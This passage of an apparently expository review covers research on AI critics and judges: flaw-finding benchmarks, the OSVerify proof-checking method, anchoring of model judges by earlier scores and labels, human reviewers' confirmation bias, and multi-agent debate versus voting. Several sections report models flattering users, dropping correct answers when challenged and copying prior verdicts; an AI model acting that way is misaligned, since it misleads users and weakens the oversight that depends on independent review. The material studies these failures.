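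*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or identified what was wrong with it, so the collection can be used to test whether a critic finds the actual fault. In most of the collection, the flaws came from models or from experts who wrote them deliberately, so they may differ from those of a model trying to deceive.

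Experts also miss errors. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model. In another collection, mathematicians had marked every step of 42 proofs as correct, but Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined the proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and found that five were wrong. Under the original labels, a critic that found the errors in those five proofs would have lost marks for false objections.

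One way to tell real criticism from a show of it is to use problems whose answers a program can check. Tanveer compared a number with the known solution, and programmers can run tests. The critic then faces the model's own errors, and no expert has to mark them. But Tanveer had to leave out proofs and symbolic answers. A right number can also come from bad reasoning, and a critic that correctly objects to the reasoning is then counted as raising a false objection. Tests have a similar gap, because they miss any bug they don't trigger.

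### Early critics found faults and invented them

In a 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues found that people reported more flaws in a summary when they could see a model's critiques. These people might simply have been accepting bad criticism, so the researchers asked the writers of some summaries to hide a flaw on purpose and record what it was. Readers with the critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted readers'. The critiques therefore helped readers produce more real criticism without making it noticeably less reliable, although more than a quarter was invalid either way.

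Saunders and colleagues trained a model to critique summaries, but it had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect. They therefore also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was helpful. Their measurements suggested that the model could sometimes recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* described a trade-off between precision and recall. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers built a search procedure that let them choose how long and how cautious a critique should be, but they did not know which setting would be best for training.

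The critic was also run on answers, many unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that badly. The critic probably exposed problems that people had missed, but some of the difference may come from reading a critique before rating the answer.

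### Separating the search from the check

A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more errors and also raise more false objections. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues presented a method called OSVerify that assigns these tasks to separate roles, on the view that checking one alleged error is easier than finding it. For a mathematical proof, it works like this:

1. A model divides the proof into two parts, then divides each part again if it can.
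2. An error finder examines the whole proof and each part, and lists specific errors with the reason each would invalidate the proof.
3. A validator takes one alleged error at a time, with the full problem and proof available, and labels it unreal, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any one alleged error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the method rejects the proof.

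The error finder can safely be suspicious because its claims don't count until the validator confirms them. This only works if the validator checks each claim itself, since a validator that only summarises the error finder's claims adds no second check.

Nie and colleagues set the threshold by capping the share of correct proofs that the method may reject, and then rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible. They call this one-sided verification. It suits research problems for which a model can produce many attempts and few are correct. Rejecting a correct proof may lose a discovery, while passing a wrong one wastes an expert's time. If a share p of the proofs is correct, and the method rejects a share t of the wrong proofs and a share f of the correct ones, then for each correct proof found, an expert must read on average

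1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)) proofs.

Suppose one proof in 100 is correct and the method rejects 5% of correct proofs (f = 5%). If it also rejects 38.4% of the wrong proofs, the expert reads about 65 proofs for each correct one. If it rejects 70.4% of the wrong proofs, the expert reads about 32.

Those two rates come from the experiments, which compared OSVerify with a simpler method that had the same model judge the whole proof 16 times and vote. The figures below are the share of wrong proofs each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones.

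| Collection of proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof, research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than voting did, and 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the validator. Raising the number of votes to 64 barely changed voting's results, so OSVerify's gain doesn't come just from more computation. Training didn't help on Hard2Verify, where the validator was already confirming nearly all the real errors that the finder had found, and the validator can't recover errors that the finder misses.

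Each collection has only 35 to 50 correct proofs, so a 5% cap allows just one or two false rejections. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same proofs they reported results on. In a fairer check, they set the threshold on 100 other correct Putnam proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 correct ones, while voting rejected no proofs. The method still can't guarantee that it won't reject a correct proof. When the cap was zero, the version without training could meet it only by accepting all the Putnam proofs, including the wrong ones.

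Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision. So the validator needs a separate label for minor errors, and a scoring system that checks only whether the conclusion is right would count some true criticism as false.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

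A critic can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. Suppose it rejects the faulty booking function, claiming that the function allows a booking from 10:30 to 11:30 when the room is taken from 10 to 11. A judge who runs that case will see the function correctly refuse the booking, and may then accept the function. The critic's verdict would still count as a success in precision, recall and J.

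Recchia and colleagues scored verdicts and reasons separately. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error.

In a harder test, models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed what was wrong with it. The best model identified the problem with the argument in 40% of cases, compared with 77% when the verdict was also wrong. Both models and people tended to overlook bad reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. But human experts scored only 26% on the harder test, so part of the difficulty may be that experts disagree about what the error is.

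A critic's correct verdict is enough for some uses but not others. A company that only wants to discard bad answers could use a critic that is right for the wrong reasons, as long as new answers resemble the ones the critic was tested on. Such a critic might be reacting to something that tends to accompany errors, such as clumsy style, and would then miss the same errors in polished prose. A judge who wants to check the objection, or a proposer who has to repair the answer, needs to know what is actually wrong with it.

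Real criticism in this fuller sense has to pass a stricter swap test, in which the critic names the actual fault in the wrong version and doesn't allege it in the right one. Whoever runs the test has to know what the fault is, either by planting it or by finding it first, so a checkable final answer isn't enough by itself.

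## What does seeing an answer or a verdict first do to a reviewer?

The swap test changes the answer and checks whether the review changes with it, whereas a test for anchoring keeps the answer fixed, changes something irrelevant to whether it is right, and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, a reviewer might reject the faulty booking function when it sees only the code, but approve the same code when a note says an earlier reviewer scored it 9 out of 10. The function double-books the room in both cases, so the change in verdict comes from the note.

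If the earlier reviewer was competent, though, the note's score of 9 is some evidence that the function works, and a reviewer who ignored it would be discarding information. Measuring anchoring therefore requires some idea of how far the score should shift a reviewer's judgment.

### Reasonable deference and copying

Suppose each question has two possible answers. The proposer is right 75% of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The odds of being right are then 3 to 1 for the proposer and 4 to 1 for the reviewer. If the reviewer works out its own answer and then finds that the proposer gave the same one, the odds multiply to 12 to 1, so its confidence should rise from 80% to about 92%. If the two answers differ, the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of the reviewer's answer, so the reviewer should keep that answer but lower its confidence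 to about 57%.

If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a less accurate reviewer should switch to the proposer's answer whenever they differ, in order to be right as often as possible. But it would then approve everything and be useless as a check. The judge already has the proposer's answer and needs an independent assessment of the question.

The earlier proposer is right 75% of the time, so 250 of the 1,000 answers in the table are wrong. In this example, the reviewer has a 50% chance of copying the answer it sees, whatever the question, and otherwise judges independently.

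| Reviewer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 600 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 92% |
| Copies half the time | 675 | 150 | 75 | 100 | 82% |

Copying cuts the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches from 80% to 40%, so three times as many get through. The reviewer's approval should then raise the judge's confidence in an answer from 75% to only 82%, but a judge who doesn't know about the copying will still raise it to 92%. The reviewer objects half as often, and 57% of the objections are right with or without copying.

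The reviewer's own accuracy falls only from 80% to 77.5%, so it hardly shows the damage. With the proposer that is right 90% of the time, copying would raise the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 85% while halving the errors it catches. A company that picked reviewers by accuracy alone could therefore favour the ones that copy. The loss grows when several models read one another's answers, because each copied answer looks like another vote.

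### Numbers that mean nothing

Researchers can separate anchoring from deference by showing a reviewer something it has no reason to trust. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known anchoring experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so it should not have affected the estimates, and the whole gap is bias.

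Psychologists measure the effect with an anchoring index, which is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or about 0.36. It would be 0 if people ignored the wheel and 1 if they repeated its number.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applied a version of this index to language models. Each prompt asked for a factual quantity and included a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed it to a reliable reference source. If a model uses evidence sensibly, its answer should shift only when the number is attributed to the reference source, and it may not shift even then if the model can already answer correctly.

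The small model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 with the random numbers, so it more or less repeated them. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, and those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one, a popular remedy, cut Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss's to 0.20. Jhang treats these averages as descriptive and didn't test them statistically.

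Jhang also gave models descriptions of people choosing between two options in everyday life, and asked how likely it was that a given option was the better one for the person. Labels that the prompt described as randomly assigned mostly had small effects on the models' answers, while a recommendation from an informed adviser had a large effect. The stronger models can evidently distinguish a random cue from advice when the prompt identifies each one, but reviewers in real use rarely get that information.

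Jhang's closest precedent for the design of this experiment was *AnchorBench*, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues published in 2026. It separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and compares different ways they enter a prompt. A plausible number might deserve some weight, so a benchmark that mixed the two kinds would count sensible deference as bias.

How strongly an anchor affects a model's answer depends heavily on what the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, in line with Jhang's low figure for the same model. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. This high index isn't clear evidence of bias, since the anchor was the only number available. People fall in between, relying partly on an anchor even when they have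 some relevant knowledge.

This pattern is awkward for oversight because an anchor does the least harm on questions the reviewer could have answered alone, while people most want to use a proposer's answer when the reviewer couldn't. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) links a model's susceptibility to anchoring to its confidence. Confidence protects against a bad anchor, but a model that is confident and wrong would presumably resist a good one too.

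Anchors can also affect how many faults a critic reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gave models short passages of learners' English with three to seven marked errors and put a number in the prompt, which shifted how many errors the models reported. If a benchmark scores critics by that count, a prompt that hints at the right total can improve the score without helping the critic find more errors.

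### Earlier scores shown to model judges

Random numbers are useful in experiments, but in practice a reviewer is more likely to see a score from an earlier round. Many systems have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the previous score often stays in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of leaving it there.

The researchers took 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The models saw the text either alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, to imitate a system in which only rejected texts are revised and resubmitted. Of 192,000 attempted evaluations,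 185,271 produced a usable score.

| Judge | Change in average score with an earlier score shown | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

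The scores of all eight judges except Llama-3.1-8B fell by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The two increases in acceptance are small enough to be chance. Larger Llama models were not consistently less affected than smaller ones, and two of the most capable judges moved the most. None of the eight is among today's leading models.

The prompt presented the earlier scores as genuine, although they were random, so a judge that lowered its own score after seeing a low one may have been deferring sensibly. If so, an earlier score of 1 should have lowered scores more than a 3.9, which is just below the threshold for acceptance. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score, with little difference between a prior score of 1 and one of 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence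 of a failing score than to how low it was.

On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The prompt with the score also added an attempt number, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Its main finding is therefore that the two together lowered scores that should have depended only on the text. Code review scores changed least, by an average of 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 for the other three types. Code may give a judge more to check, but five texts are too few to tell whether that explains the difference.

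### When the earlier verdict is wrong

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted each message into one of three categories, so the correct verdict was known. An older model had classified only about half of the messages correctly, and GPT-4.1 reviewed the messages again.

Without any history, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older model's 222 mistakes, compared with 11.3% when it could see the original wrong label. Seeing the label reduced corrections by 48%, about the same as the loss in the example of the reviewer that copies half the time.

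For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers attached a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the planted label on 17, or 10.2%. This effect was much weaker than in the other group, most likely because messages that one model misclassified are harder for the next, and a model's real mistake is more plausible than a random wrong label. The rate at which a reviewer copies varies, unlike in the example, and is probably higher on difficult cases, where the earlier verdict is also more likely to be wrong.

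Warning the judge to disregard the history helped with the campaign messages but not with the summary. On the campaign messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy in the group with random labels, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still switched to the planted label. On the summary, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. Telling the model to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the history out of the prompt, as a review in a fresh session does.

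### Explanations that follow the label

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanations show signs that a label influenced its verdict, which would make this problem easier to check for. A model wrote two summaries of the same document with the same content in different words. Five small open models then compared them, with labels claiming that one came from a language model and the other from a traditional summarising program. The researchers could hide the labels, swap them, or replace them with a meaningless but official-looking badge.

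Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed a great deal once labels appeared. For two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, between a quarter and two-fifths of these explanations used language that fitted the label. The other three models rarely did this. The reasons in such an explanation appear to come from the text, and a reader would see no sign that a different label would have produced different reasons.

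The evidence on verdicts is less clear. With the original labels, all the movement in verdicts went towards the answer that the label favoured. With swapped labels, almost none of it did. If labels simply pulled verdicts towards the answer they favoured, swapping them should have reversed the direction of movement. The measure also records only the direction of movement, so a tiny shift can get the maximum score. But in another test, models that first judged with swapped labels and then learned the true ones changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases.

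Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge gather evidence before it states any preference:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passage that supports each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The system locks the notes, so the judge can't edit them later.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
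4. The scores add up to a ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict after learning the true labels in only 5% to 22% of cases. When they saw no labels, they declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs, whereas judges without the procedure almost never declared a tie.

Locking the notes seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues also asked judges to reason by criterion without locked notes, then made one summary wordier or more confident in tone without changing its content. These judges moved further towards the altered summary than judges with no special instructions, while Proof-Before-Preference almost eliminated the movement. Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning strengthened the effect of an earlier score. Once a judge has seen the cue, more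 reasoning gives it more opportunity to justify the judgement the cue suggests.

Zhou's result on grade-school mathematics fits this reading, since judges that committed to their own answer first almost stopped accepting the wrong one they were shown. A summary has no such answer to commit to, so notes are the nearest substitute. The case for Proof-Before-Preference is also incomplete because the summaries were equally good. A judge could do well by declaring ties, which the procedure makes more common. The experiment doesn't establish that such a judge would still notice when one answer is worse, and it reports no confidence intervals.

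### Pleasing the author or the user

Besides scores and labels, a reviewer may also respond to a person's wishes, which is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that assistants of that time gave warmer feedback on the same text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. This was partly because the human ratings used for training sometimes favoured a response that matched the user's views over a correct one.

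An author's opinion of a text, like a score, can carry information, so isolating sycophancy requires a case in which the user's identity is irrelevant. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used disputes between two people. The original prompt labeled the arguments "My side" and "Their side", and a blinded version used labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The arguments were the same, so any extra support for "My side" came from knowing which party was asking.

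The two models they tested could also ask a blinded copy of themselves for its opinion. They rarely did so unprompted, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information. The researchers therefore supplied the blinded copy's verdict directly. One model adopted it in 85% of cases and the other in 79%. This reduced sycophancy much more than instructions in the prompt did, but a measurable amount remained.

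Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they favoured the user despite being told not to and despite having an unbiased verdict. A plainer description is that knowing the user's side still influenced the model's output after it received that verdict. Either way, the blinded verdict is more useful to a developer if it goes straight to the judge than if it passes through a model that knows which side the user is on.

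A reviewer can also face pressure after giving a verdict. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), models recommended a price for a product when a user had suggested a different one. A single follow-up, "Are you sure?", often made Claude drop its recommendation and adopt the user's price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised more cautiously. The question contains no argument about the product, so it did not justify a new price. A critic with the same weakness could withdraw a sound objection as soon as the proposer challenged it.

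### People who check a model's answers

Human reviewers have the same difficulty, and some encouraging results may have hidden it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

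In the 399 conversations about MMLU questions, people who ended with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, and people who ended with the wrong one sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model produced the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

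A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work without checking anything. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model scores 70%, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 82%, but they catch none of the model's mistakes on questions the person couldn't answer. As models improve, questions the person can't answer make up more of the total, and the advantage over the model alone disappears.

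The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. The number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy on a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People couldn't have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy wouldn't have helped.

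In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could converse with it answered 69% correctly. Another group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people better conditions. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each one, a participant

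1. stated how likely each option seemed;
2. read GPT-4's answer and its explanation, knowing that such answers were correct most of the time but not always;
3. gave a revised probability;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave a final probability.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

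GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who accepted all its answers without checking would have scored 75%. Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference well within chance. Despite hours of research, neither group did better than someone who hadn't checked at all.

Participants gave GPT-4's answer a higher probability of being right after reading it, and a higher one again after doing their research, even for the 12 questions it got wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative, but not enough to turn them against the wrong answers on average.

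Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants' accounts suggest a more specific mistake, in which many searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as support for its answer. One wrote that since no information disputed the answer, "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

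Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never contradicts a right answer. If the research would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise confidence to 94%. If it would expose only 20%, confidence should rise to just 79%. The searches in this experiment were probably closer to the 20% case. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority.

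Some increase in confidence was therefore reasonable, even where the answer was wrong, so the rise alone doesn't measure the bias. Everybody also saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. Measuring the effect of that would require another group to research the same questions for 20 minutes without seeing the answer.

The research questions may even have done harm. Among the first 67 participants, the group that received them did slightly worse on every main measure, though the remaining 39 showed no such difference. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some people worked through the questions mechanically instead of thinking about the answer. They restrict their conclusions to simple forms of help, two-option questions and reviewers without expertise, and they didn't test a debate with several turns. Results might be better with expert reviewers or easier material.

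Hiding the answer may not fully solve the problem either, because a reviewer who can guess what a model would say can be biased towards that answer without reading it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The person already knows what the model will say, and its good record on other questions inclines them to believe it.

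## What happens when models read one another's answers and revise their own?

In multi-agent debate, each model reviews its peers' answers while still working on its own, so one early mistake can anchor the whole group. In one example, Du and colleagues had copies of the same model debate how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy muddled its algebra and answered 225, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

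Arithmetic, described earlier, showed the clearest gain. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy of the model scored 77%, a majority vote of three copies 81%, and debate 85%. Each figure has a margin of about four points, so debate's lead over voting could be chance. Debate also raised accuracy from 66% to 74% on biographies of computer scientists and from 64% to 71% on MMLU. Du and colleagues didn't test voting on these two tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare. That is true of the biographies, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so they could have counted votes there.

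Sometimes every model's first answer was wrong and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do. In one problem, a 200 GB download ran at 2 GB a minute, stopped after 40%, and restarted from the beginning 20 minutes later. ChatGPT first answered that the download would take 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT correctly worked out 160. But it might have found its mistake by trying again without Bard's answer.

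### The vote that debate has to beat

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the models debate and score 78%, they have done no better than voting. With five models, debate would have to beat 83.7%. Models that share mistakes gain less from voting, so researchers have to measure the vote's accuracy rather than calculate it.

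A debate can also raise each model's accuracy through majority voting alone. If each of the three models sees the others' answers and adopts the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4% without any model examining an argument. The group's majority answer doesn't change. Exchanging answers can instead remove the benefit of having three models. If they all copy one model chosen at random, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

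### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by taking a vote before and after debate. They used five copies of a small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
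| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Much of voting's lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and five rounds of debate scored 67%. On the other six tests, two rounds of debate scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. A larger Qwen model gave similar results on two of the tests, where the vote matched or slightly beat debate.

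Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When it sees an answer, including its own, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose a copy starts with a weight of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it has a 70% chance of being right. It then sees three answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average 2.1 of the answers are right, so the expected weights are 9.1 and 3.9, and the chance of being right is still 9.1/13, or 70%. Three right answers would have raised it to 77%, and three wrong ones would have lowered it to 54%. This makes the chance of being right a martingale, a quantity that can move either way but stays the same on average.

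This proof treats each answer as a vote and ignores the reasoning behind it, so it can't rule out that models learn from one another's reasoning. But in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

### Ten copies revising alone

Comparing debate with a vote controls for the number of models, but not for the extra attempts that debate gives each model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether the extra attempts alone would help as much. In each of three versions, they ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds and then took a vote. In debate, each copy saw its own previous answer and the answers, reasoning and stated confidence of the other nine. In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third version, it also saw other copies' solutions to unrelated problems,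 which made the prompt longer without adding relevant information.

The mathematics test, GSM-Hard, consists of grade-school problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The last two columns show how often a copy in a debate changed a right answer to a wrong one, or corrected a wrong one, from one round to the next.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
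|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

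Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, mostly because each copy had to read the answers of nine others. In five of the six cases, reading solutions to unrelated problems did less harm than reading solutions to the problem being solved.

The two rates on the right apply to different numbers of answers, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more answers changed. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and changed 12.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this exchange constructive and blame the final vote for the poor result. But about 60 of every 100 answers were right before the debate, so a round would lose about 7.7 right answers and gain about 7.6, which alone explains why accuracy didn't improve.

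Models also lose some right answers when they revise without debate. On GSM-Hard, Qwen lost 6.2% of its right answers when it revised alone, almost as many as in debate. Ministral's losses were much larger. In 100 cases, its copies failed in debate but succeeded with self-correction, and in 56 of these, most of the copies had been right before they read one another's answers.

Debate can make models agree more without making their answers more accurate. On GSM-Hard, an average of 68% of the Llama copies gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 47% after self-correction, but debate was no more accurate than self-correction. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of confidence would therefore trust the debate's answers too much.

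These results come from small models and can depend heavily on the set-up. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited Ministral to 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, most of its debate answers were cut off, and debate scored 26 points lower than self-correction. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens narrowed the gap to three points. In a check with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%.

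### Changes that would have happened anyway

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, traced individual changes of answer to their likely source. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from a harder version of MMLU and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of these disputed questions, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time:

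- **Alone.** The copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. It changed its answer in 37% of cases.
- **Positions.** It saw the others' answers but not their reasoning. It changed in 47% of cases.
- **Reasoning.** It saw both. It changed in 51% of cases.

More than a third of the answers would have changed with no peers at all, so looking only at the last condition could overstate the effect of debate. Hao and colleagues therefore sorted each change by the least information that produced it, and counted changes in the last two rows only if the copy adopted a peer's answer.

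| When the copy changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing positions | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 right answers, and seeing positions added another 54. The changes that happened only when copies saw reasoning produced a net loss of 20. This last row covers only copies that kept their answers in the other two conditions, so it doesn't measure the full effect of reasoning. Across all copies on the disputed questions, accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% with positions and 45.9% with reasoning.

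That improvement did not carry over to the majority vote. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time after the copies reconsidered, whether they did so alone or after reading their peers' reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Individual copies can improve without helping the group if they switch to an answer that would have won the vote anyway.

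Bad reasoning can also persuade models. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a wrong answer from one peer in each of 500 cases, chosen because the model seemed easy to sway in them. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone, 78% when it came with text that resembled reasoning but didn't address the problem, and 87% when it came with a plausible wrong argument. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead, with rates of 20%, 12% and 37%. The irrelevant text made it less likely to accept the answer, but the wrong argument still made it much more likely to.

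### Stated disagreement and held answers

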